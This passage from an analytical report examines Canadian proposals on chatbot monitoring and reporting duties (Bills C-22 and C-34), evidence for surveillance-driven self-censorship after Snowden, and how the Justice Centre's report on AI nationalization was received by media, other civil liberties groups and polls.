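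The House still has to vote on the minister's motion, and the Senate then has to accept the House's decision or insist on its own amendments. If the start dates in the March text still stand, Part 1 will take effect 180 days after the bill becomes law, so the new orders won't be available before June 2027. Part 2 will start on a date cabinet chooses, and nobody will have to retain metadata until cabinet or the minister imposes that duty.

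## Do people censor themselves when they think they are watched?

Hannaford's remaining objection applies even if police never read anyone's chats, as long as people believe they might. He writes that if users think someone is monitoring them, self-censorship becomes "a rational and prevalent behaviour", and that they will avoid speculative questions, controversial topics and imaginative scenarios that others could mistake for criminal intent. Lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or inquiry because they fear that someone is watching.

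The argument has three steps:

1. People come to believe that their chats may reach the police.
2. They therefore stop asking some lawful questions.
3. Research, writing and public debate suffer.

Hannaford offers one survey as evidence for all three steps. A survey can test the first step, but testing the second means comparing what people asked before and after they learned about the monitoring, ideally alongside topics nobody would be afraid to ask about. The third is the hardest to test, because nobody knows what would have come of questions people never asked. Someone who avoids asking a chatbot may find the answer in a library book, and then debate loses nothing.

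### The PEN survey

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and obtaining user data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. Hannaford's source is *Chilling Effects* (2013), a report by the writers' organization PEN America on a survey of its members four months later.

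The FDR Group, an opinion research company, ran the survey online. PEN's director emailed 6,570 members on 10 October and sent two reminders. By 21 October, 528 people had completed the questionnaire, a response rate of about 8 percent. Of these, 86 percent were writers, and the rest were editors, translators and agents, whose answers didn't differ in substance. Hannaford describes them all as writers. He cites the first three results below but not the fourth, which concerns the activity closest to using a chatbot.

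| What the survey asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| How worried they were about "current levels of government surveillance of Americans" | 85% very or somewhat worried |
| Whether they approved of the government collecting phone and internet data to fight terrorism | 66% disapproved, 12% approved, 22% not sure |
| Whether, in the past year or two, they had avoided writing or speaking on a topic because they thought the government might be monitoring them | 16% had, 11% had seriously considered it, 70% had not |
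| Whether, for the same reason, they had avoided searches or websites on controversial or suspicious topics | 16% had, 12% had seriously considered it, 70% had not |

The 85 and 66 percent figures measure opinions, and someone can disapprove of surveillance without changing what they write. Only the last two questions are about behaviour, and in both, people report what they did and why in a single answer. These questions also cover "the past year or two", most of which came before the leaks. With no earlier survey for comparison, the answers can't show that the leaks changed anything.

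The low response rate also makes the 16 percent figure uncertain. The invitation described the research, so members who cared about surveillance were probably more likely to reply. The FDR Group noted that the opposite bias was also possible, because people who were especially afraid of online surveillance might have avoided an online survey about it. About 84 of the 528 respondents said they had avoided a topic. If none of the members who didn't reply had done so, the true share would be just over 1 percent. The true share is probably well above that, but there is no way to determine it from this survey.

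Writers also don't represent the general public well. PEN America compared its members with the public, of whom only 44 percent disapproved of the data collection. A Pew Research Center survey of American adults (2015) is a better guide to ordinary users. A quarter of those who knew about the surveillance programs said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat since the leaks, and 17 percent said they had changed how they used search engines, which could mean avoiding a sensitive search or just switching to a different search engine. PEN later surveyed 772 writers in 50 countries and again found widespread worry, but The Intercept (2015) noted that these respondents were self-selected.

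Hannaford writes that the reluctance was "particularly pronounced" among writers inclined to criticize the government or address sensitive topics. The PEN survey doesn't contain that finding. PEN America lists criticism of the government among the subjects that members said they avoided, but it didn't compare critics with other writers. The differences it reported concern age and foreign contacts. Among members under 50, 38 percent had avoided a topic or seriously considered doing so, compared with 23 percent of older members.

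The survey is more useful as evidence that chilling effects happen at all. One member thought of researching a book about American civil defence during the Cold War but put the idea aside, wondering how searches for "nuclear blast" and "bomb shelters" would look. This case includes all three of Hannaford's steps, even though the subject was harmless. Another member said surveillance hadn't stopped them from researching or writing about anything, though they had become more careful on the phone.

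### Wikipedia and Google after the leaks

Researchers can use records of what people read online without asking them to explain themselves. Such evidence also met a legal need, because in 2013 the US Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance, calling fears of a chilling effect too speculative. In *Chilling Effects*, a law journal article with the same title as PEN's report, Penney (2016) tested whether people read less about terrorism on Wikipedia after the leaks.

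Jonathon Penney took 48 English-language articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, using a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security watches for on social media. He counted their views each month from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in all. He then fitted a statistical model that, in simplified form, looks like this:

views = starting level + (monthly trend × time) + sudden change in June 2013 + (change in trend × months since June 2013)

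If the leaks had no effect, the last two terms should be close to zero. Instead, monthly views immediately fell by nearly a million, or more than 30 percent. Part of that result came from two wars in Gaza, which drew readers to the article on Hamas. That article had 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an average month outside the wars. Without it, views immediately fell by just under 25 percent, and the trend changed from rising to falling.

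But traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by 15 percent in June 2013, which leaves a drop of about 10 points that could be due to the leaks. Penney then compared the 30 terrorism articles that raters had found most sensitive with articles about domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. Traffic to the sensitive articles fell by 26 percent, seven points more than the 19 percent drop for the security articles after he removed two with unusual spikes. The drop for the security articles was not statistically significant. When he corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the next, the drops were 25 and 7 percent, a gap of 18 points. There is reasonable evidence of an effect, but the estimate of its size depends heavily on the statistical model.

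Reviewers disagreed about Penney's study. *Recent research* (2017), in Wikipedia's community newspaper *The Signpost*, praised its "methodological diligence". Salzberg (2019), in a court filing titled *Second Salzberg Declaration*, called Penney's model "deeply flawed" and its results misleading, whether applied to the combined views or to each article separately. Salzberg and Penney were opponents in the litigation. The Hamas article shows that one popular page can shift the total, so combined views should be interpreted carefully.

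Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had already used the same keyword list to study Google. For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), they collected weekly data from 2013 on 282 search terms in 11 countries, including Canada. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term, partly on how likely it was to get somebody into trouble with the US government. Searches for terms rated high on that risk fell by roughly 10 percent after the leaks, although Penney cites the study's result as 5 percent. The drop in the United States was mainly in these searches, while people in other countries also searched less for personally embarrassing terms. Google publishes only an index of relative popularity, so the number of searches behind these declines is unknown. Few people seem to have switched to a more private search engine. DuckDuckGo, the best known, had only 0.4 percent of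 Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney said that researchers at MIT had reproduced his Wikipedia findings. He meant the Google study, which came first and was a model for his own. The two studies support each other less than independent replications would, because they share a keyword list and an event. If something else reduced such searches in June 2013, it could have skewed both results. Penney said that a newer study he did with the law professor Danielle Citron again found a chilling effect in Google and Wikipedia data. That study uses a different event, the US Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ending the constitutional right to abortion.

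*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* used evidence from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to track American web users for 30 weeks after the leaks. Their interest in privacy rose briefly, then returned to its earlier level or fell below it. Use of Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously, grew by at most 10 percent, and only for a few weeks. These findings seem to be evidence against self-censorship, but the study measured whether people looked up privacy or protected themselves, not whether they avoided sensitive subjects such as dirty bombs, which they could do without new software.

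Some people probably did avoid some lawful subjects after learning that the government might be watching. The effect was clearest for terrorism and for terms likely to cause trouble with the government, and these studies provide little evidence about ordinary questions. They also don't test Hannaford's third step, that innovation slows and democratic debate weakens. A drop in page views doesn't show whether a student gave up on an essay or borrowed a book instead.

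### What people tell chatbots

No study seems to have compared what people ask chatbots before and after they learn that a company may report them to police. The closest recent work is *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), which looked at how women use chatbots to ask about sexual and reproductive health. Some participants feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion, or that the chatbot would flag them. Participants still typed in sensitive details, and the study suggests that they weighed the benefits against the risks. But all of them already used chatbots, so the study would have missed women who avoided them out of fear.

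ChatGPT is a harder test of Hannaford's claim, because OpenAI already scans chats and reports users to police when their chats meet a threshold it sets itself. Canadians have had good reason to know this since February 2026. If monitoring makes self-censorship common, it should already be common on ChatGPT.

Total use doesn't seem to have fallen. Hannaford cites about 900 million weekly users, from an article published a week after the shooter's ban became public. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total. The two figures may not cover the same products, and most of those users live outside Canada and may never have heard of Tumbler Ridge. People can also keep using a service they no longer trust. After the Snowden leaks, Facebook reported that its users trusted it less but visited just as often, according to *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*.

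A total would also not show the kind of self-censorship that worries Hannaford, because a man might still ask ChatGPT for recipes every evening but no longer tell it about his violent dreams. OpenAI could look for this by comparing how often Canadians raised sensitive subjects before and after the news broke, but it does not appear to have published such figures.

### Whether a state duty would add to the chill

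Hannaford compares a monitored chatbot with a private one, but ChatGPT isn't private now. The relevant question is how much more its users would hold back if the law required OpenAI to report them.

In his interview with Hendrix, Penney names four things that deepen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty about the rules, a threat that seems personal, and the power of whoever is watching. A reporting duty might not increase observation much, since OpenAI's software already checks chats. The watcher's power matters more, since the state can punish people in ways a company can't. But a user whom OpenAI reports voluntarily also ends up dealing with the police, so a duty would mainly change how likely that is.

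Suppose a novelist wants to ask how her character could smuggle a rifle into a school. Today a reviewer might see her question and dismiss it. If companies began reporting anything doubtful to avoid penalties, as Hannaford predicts, she would have more reason not to ask. Switching to another company covered by the law wouldn't help, though she could still run an open-weight model at home. The additional chilling effect of a reporting duty therefore depends largely on how much it leads companies to over-report.

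The Snowden studies give Hannaford some support. People appear to have searched Google differently once they learned that the government could get its data, even though Google was a private company. In PEN America's survey, 78 percent were very concerned about technology companies giving the government large amounts of personal information, compared with 57 percent who were very concerned about corporations tracking consumers. However, a duty to report a few dangerous users is much narrower than the NSA's bulk collection. The metadata retention in Bill C-22 is a closer parallel, because it could cover every customer of a company. A chatbot run by a government department would probably deter people most, since the state would hold the conversations from the start.

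A new law might have little effect on people who never notice it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), which presents a mathematical model of how people respond to surveillance and punishment, cites research in which personal legal threats and certain government surveillance caused more self-censorship than statutes did. By that logic, a story about police visiting a neighbour over a chat would deter more people than a vote in Parliament. A chatbot that breaks off a conversation, as Bill C-34 would require when users express violent intentions, might also deter more people than the vote, because the interruption would feel personal.

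Some of the people deterred by monitoring would be those who most need help. A teenager frightened by his own violent thoughts might stop describing them to a chatbot, and so never see the crisis line that Bill C-34 would require it to offer. Someone planning an attack might also stop asking for advice, which would be a benefit, but he would then leave fewer warning signs to report.

Bill C-34 would require companies to publish their criteria for contacting police. Publishing them could reassure the novelist if the criteria were narrow and she read them, but it would also remind everyone else that the company checks what they type.

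## Who took up the report

Hannaford's report seems to have had little effect outside the Justice Centre. One news site wrote about it, and the centre's president, John Carpay, made many of the same arguments in a newspaper column. A week after publishing the report, the centre was pressing MPs on Bill C-22, and in June it began a campaign against Bill C-34.

### Press coverage

The Western Standard, a conservative news site in Calgary, appears to be the only outlet that covered the report. Its article identifies Hannaford as its retired opinion editor. The Justice Centre does not mention this connection in the report or the news release.

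The article follows the release closely. It lists the same six concerns in the same order, then the same five recommendations, and ends with the same Hannaford quote about public safety and fundamental freedoms. It quotes nobody else, so readers don't learn what Sanders and Schneier proposed or how they might answer him.

The article goes further than its source in one place. The release from the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms mentions "broader failures in existing public systems" when it questions whether nationalization would have prevented the attack. The article turns this into an argument that such failures were "likely more relevant than technology access itself". Hannaford asks whether a state-controlled or heavily regulated AI sector would have made a difference, but he doesn't rank the causes of the shooting.

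The site had covered an earlier Justice Centre report on digital identity and government monitoring. In June, the Western Standard covered the campaign against Bill C-34. Its article again stayed close to the centre's release, but this time ended with a sentence on the government's reasons for the bill.

Sanders and Schneier don't appear to have replied to Hannaford. No national newspaper seems to have covered the report, and no academic or other civil liberties group seems to have commented on it. It is unclear whether anyone has cited it in Parliament. Geist (2026) shares Hannaford's objection to making chatbot companies report users to police, but his op-ed appeared in March, two months before the report.

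The Justice Centre itself made little use of the report. Carpay didn't cite it when he wrote to MPs about Bill C-22 a week later, and Hannaford left it out of the bibliography of his next report.

### Carpay's column

Carpay's column in the Epoch Times, a conservative newspaper, doesn't mention the report either, but it repeats several of Hannaford's sentences with small changes. The headline is *Why Nationalized AI Would Be a Disaster for Privacy Rights*, but Carpay uses the word "nationalization" only once in the text and never mentions Sanders and Schneier.

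Hannaford writes that nationalization and regulation would normalize routine government access to private communications "without judicial authorization". One of Carpay's changes, adding "depending on the specific implementation", makes this more accurate, because Parliament could require a warrant before police saw anyone's chats, whoever owned the chatbot.

Most of the column is a general defence of privacy, whose value the report largely takes for granted. Carpay argues that people with nothing to hide still value the freedom to explore ideas and meet others without the state watching, just as they would object to a neighbour who knew everything about them. Hannaford's warning about self-censorship depends on people changing what they ask, and the evidence for that is limited. Carpay's argument fills this gap, because if privacy is valuable in itself, a government that reads someone's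 chats wrongs them even if they don't change what they ask.

Carpay's historical argument is weaker. He writes that 20th-century governments murdered more of their own citizens than there were soldiers killed in battle, and that Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot used surveillance as one of their tools. But none of them had to persuade an independent judge before reading someone's mail. The dispute in Canada is largely about when police should need a judge's approval, and Carpay accepts surveillance under a warrant. He also claims that Canada's warrant system has struck the right balance "for centuries", but Parliament did not require judges to approve wiretaps until 1974.

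He also adds a different explanation for mass shootings. He blames family breakdown, fatherless homes, loneliness, the absence of community, declining mental health and a loss of respect for human life, and argues that surveillance addresses none of these. He offers no evidence that any of them led to the Tumbler Ridge attack, and no policy to reverse them. Even if he is right about the causes, police would still have to decide what to do about a person who was already describing gun violence to a chatbot, and a country can have a rule for that case while also trying to reduce loneliness.

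### From nationalization to the two bills

The Justice Centre had already launched a national petition asking MPs to defeat Bill C-22 when the report came out. On 12 May, Carpay (2026) set out the centre's objections in more detail in *Privacy is the shield of a free people*, a brief to the House of Commons public safety committee. He took the title from a line in his column and copied much of Hannaford's passage on section 8, but did not mention AI, OpenAI or Tumbler Ridge.

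The brief is more careful than the report on several points. Carpay covers the warrantless demands to telecommunications companies that Hannaford overlooked. He also cites more suitable paragraphs of *Spencer* and correctly describes *Reeves* as a case about a shared computer.

Carpay was also more willing to compromise. Hannaford had told Parliament to reject the bill, whereas Carpay asked for six changes and wanted the government to withdraw it only if MPs refused them:

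- Delete the production order for subscriber information.
- Delete the power to make companies retain metadata.
- Let a Federal Court judge, instead of the minister, issue orders to individual companies.
- Remove or narrow the ban on companies disclosing those orders.
- Exempt doctors, lawyers, therapists and similar professions from orders for subscriber information.
- Make Part 2 expire after three years unless Parliament renews it.

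He has good reason to delete the production order rather than raise its standard, because an order with the higher standard would only duplicate the general production order.

But one of his examples is wrong. Carpay writes that Australian police gained unauthorized access to the data of more than 3,000 people, in addition to journalists. According to the Guardian headline in his footnote, police in the Australian Capital Territory unlawfully accessed metadata 3,000 times. They may have looked up the same person more than once. The centre repeated the mistake in its news release, *Justice Centre submits parliamentary brief opposing Bill C-22*, and the socially conservative news site LifeSiteNews then repeated it in *Canadians warned about Liberal bill's 'serious threat to privacy rights'* (2026).

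The centre announced its letter-writing campaign in a June release, *Justice Centre launches national campaign opposing Bill C-34*. The release begins with the ban on social media accounts for children under 16, then discusses chatbots. It doesn't mention state ownership.

In August, Hannaford (2026) published *The Safe Social Media Act*, an 18-page report on the bill. He devotes about two pages to chatbots and more to the under-16 ban. He mentions Tumbler Ridge once, as the presumed reason for the chatbot rules, and doesn't mention nationalization. He still worries that the government could steer a model's answers, but now through a regulator that could keep adding to the list of harmful things a chatbot must not do.

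Several sentences in those two pages match Luke Neilson's Epoch Times column on the bill almost word for word, including the mistaken claim that a chatbot would have to refer a user's conversation to a crisis service. Neilson noted that companies would disclose their criteria for contacting police "if any exist". Hannaford leaves out that qualifier, which makes it sound as if every company would need such criteria.

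In the August report, Hannaford also recommends some regulation, which he had accepted only in general terms in the May report. He supports age checks for pornography sites and wants Parliament to explore making companies liable for giving people access to pornography "and other online harms". Both proposals are hard to reconcile with his other arguments. He says that making adults show ID or scan their faces to use social media is a search or seizure under section 8, but an adult visiting a pornography site has at least as much reason to want anonymity. Civil liability could also cause the over-reporting he fears. The Gebala family is trying to hold a company liable for an online harm through their negligence suit, which he discussed in May under the heading of increased regulation.

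The centre's change of subject made practical sense. Bills C-22 and C-34 could both become law, while no bill would have created a state-owned chatbot and the government's June AI strategy didn't propose one. But the change suggests that the centre saw nationalization as a less urgent danger than the title of its May report implied.

### Other civil liberties groups

Groups with quite different politics also opposed Bill C-22. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), which is older and politically broader than the Justice Centre, wrote a joint submission on the bill with Citizen Lab. In November, CCLA's *UN Human Rights Watchdog Finds Proposed Surveillance Law (Bill C-22) Runs Afoul* (2026) publicized a UN human rights body's finding that the bill violates international standards. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a coalition of 45 organizations including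 unions and groups representing immigrants and refugees, formed after Canada passed its Anti-Terrorism Act in 2001. In its brief, ICLMG asked MPs to vote against Bill C-22, or at least to make major changes to Part 1 and withdraw Part 2.

OpenMedia, which campaigns for an open and affordable internet, also wanted Part 2 dropped. In a joint statement published by ICLMG in June, OpenMedia's executive director, Matt Hatfield, argued that the bill would force companies to build weaknesses into their systems just as AI was becoming very good at finding them, a point Hannaford had missed. He added that the US government had just had the most capable model withdrawn because of the vulnerabilities it could find. A tool built for police to read a company's data would be more dangerous to own if an attacker's AI could find a way into it.

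The groups disagree much more about regulating companies. The Justice Centre wants Parliament to reject Bill C-34 and enforce existing criminal law. In OpenMedia's *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026), Hatfield called for major amendments, especially to the age checks, but wanted MPs to keep the requirement that large platforms plan for the worst illegal content. OpenMedia's supporters had sent the government nearly 3,000 messages asking for such a law. ICLMG's *Much Needed Online Safety Rules Must Not be Used as Backdoor* (2026) also accepts the need for a framework to hold corporations accountable, but objects to the bill's definitions of terrorism and violent extremism.

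The CCLA comes closest to Hannaford's reasoning. Its executive director, Howard Sapers, predicted that companies would be "tempted to over-comply" with Bill C-34 at the expense of users' privacy and expression, the same argument Hannaford makes about over-reporting, but applied to the whole bill. Sapers drew a different conclusion, saying that greater accountability for technology companies was "long overdue" and should come through clear, targeted rules. The CCLA's suggestions include privacy by default and limits on profiling and endless scrolling, none of which would send users' messages to the police.

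Even groups politically closer to the Justice Centre accept some rules for chatbots. The Canadian Constitution Foundation, which also fought the government over the Emergencies Act, wants Parliament to abandon Bill C-34. But its interim litigation director, Josh Dehaas, said in *CCF warns Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) poses grave risk* that stopping AI from telling users to commit crimes or harm themselves would "easily pass" the constitutional test for limits on expression.

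ICLMG has the most developed alternative to Hannaford's position. In January, before the shooting, it and more than 160 other organizations launched a public consultation on AI because they thought the government's had been too short and too friendly to industry. *People’s Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ICLMG's submission in March, calls for a law covering both companies and the state, including the police and intelligence agencies. It cites the RCMP's use of facial recognition software from Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of images of people from the internet without their consent. The RCMP had denied using the software until a leak in 2020 showed that it had.

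In that example, a private company gathered the data and a police force used it in secret. The two sides of the nationalization debate tend to treat these dangers separately. Hannaford concentrates on the state getting data from AI companies and pays little attention to the AI tools that police buy from them. ICLMG proposes an independent regulator, whose appointment both Houses of Parliament would have to approve. Hannaford's main complaint about Bill C-34's Digital Safety Commission is that it would be unelected and largely unaccountable. A parliamentary vote on its members would partly address that.

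### What the polls found

In a Leger poll from August 2025, before the shooting, 85 percent of Canadian respondents wanted governments to regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, CTV News reported.

The most relevant later survey is the Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), which covered 4,005 adults in mid-March, about five weeks after the attack. One question was whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to tell Canadian authorities when someone uses a chatbot to discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics".

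| Answer | All | Men 18–34 | Women 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, even if it's potentially illegal | 32% | 17% | 46% |
| Yes, if it's illegal | 45% | 47% | 41% |
| No, not at all | 9% | 14% | 2% |
| Not sure | 15% | 21% | 11% |

The institute summarized this as three-quarters of Canadians supporting a reporting duty, but the two "yes" answers describe very different laws. Most conversations about violence are legal, so a duty limited to illegal activity might not have covered Van Rootselaar's chats. Only a third of respondents chose the broader duty, which is closer to what British Columbia wanted and Hannaford feared. The question also didn't mention violence, so some respondents may have been thinking of fraud or drugs.

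The Logic, a Canadian business news site, surveyed its subscribers about a measure closer to the real proposals, a legal duty for AI chatbot firms to report suspected violence. Of those who responded, 77 percent supported it (El Shennawy, 2026, *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence*). Respondents chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence of what Canadians in general think.

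Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) reports a survey begun two days after Hannaford's report came out. Sixty-eight percent said governments must heavily regulate AI and technology companies even if it slows development, and 16 percent would let the companies regulate themselves. Among 2025 Conservative voters, the figures were 52 and 30 percent. Respondents had no option for light or narrowly targeted rules, roughly the kind Hannaford says he might accept, so the poll probably overstates support for heavy regulation.

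Seventy-four percent of the same respondents said no government was equipped to regulate AI quickly enough to keep up. Hannaford also doubts the government's competence, but most Canadians seem to want it to regulate AI anyway.

None of these polls asked about a state-owned chatbot. In the May survey, 46 percent said Canada needed domestic AI infrastructure to keep digital services under Canadian control, while 25 percent said this wasn't really a concern. But 70 percent wanted the government to be cautious about adopting AI, and only 20 percent wanted it to invest actively in AI for public services. Sanders and Schneier want a public model for many of those services.
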